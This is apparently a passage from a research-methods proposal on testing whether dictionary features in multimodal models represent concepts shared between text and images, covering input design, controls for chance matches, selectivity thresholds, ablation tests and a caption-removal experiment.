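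Each concept needs matching sets of photographs, drawings, pictures of its written name, typed sentences that use the name, and typed sentences that describe it without naming it. Any writing in the photographs should be covered. For the Golden Gate Bridge, the inputs should also include pictures of other red suspension bridges and unrelated photographs of the same coast. New photographs would be best, because a model may have memorised a famous one with its caption.

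Searching a large dictionary for the feature that best fits a concept produces accidental matches, just as searching many pairs of layers does. If an unrelated feature fires on any given photograph with probability 1%, it fires on all three of a set of three with probability one in a million, so about 12 of 12 million features would do so by chance. With ten photographs, accidental matches practically disappear, provided the photographs have nothing else in common. Researchers should therefore choose the feature using half of the inputs and measure it on the other half. They should also repeat the procedure with the concepts' labels shuffled, as Gröger and colleagues did with captions, to see how many matches remain.

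All four tests apply to each chosen feature. The researchers would measure selectivity and sensitivity separately for typed text and for pictures, and compare the feature's response to its concept with its response to unrelated images. A feature might count as shared if, in both modalities, it fires on at least half of the inputs for its concept and at most 1% of other inputs. For the causal test, they would switch the feature off for photographs and for typed questions, and check whether this does more damage than switching off an unrelated feature of similar strength.

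The final figure should be the percentage of concepts that have a feature shared between text and images, rather than the percentage of features that are shared, which depends on how many narrow or unused features a dictionary contains. With 400 concepts, the margin of error is at most about five percentage points. If the percentage rises with model size when the dictionaries have the same number of live features and reconstruct about equally well, model size is the likely cause. If it changes with the dictionary but is the same across models at each dictionary size, earlier differences between models may have come from the dictionaries.

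Testing the effect of training requires a second experiment, with model size held fixed. Researchers could remove the captions from the photographs of half the concepts but keep the photographs and the ordinary text about those concepts. If the concepts without captions still developed shared features, the model would have connected their pictures with words through what it learned from the other concepts, much as an adapter may do between two networks that already represent things in similar ways.
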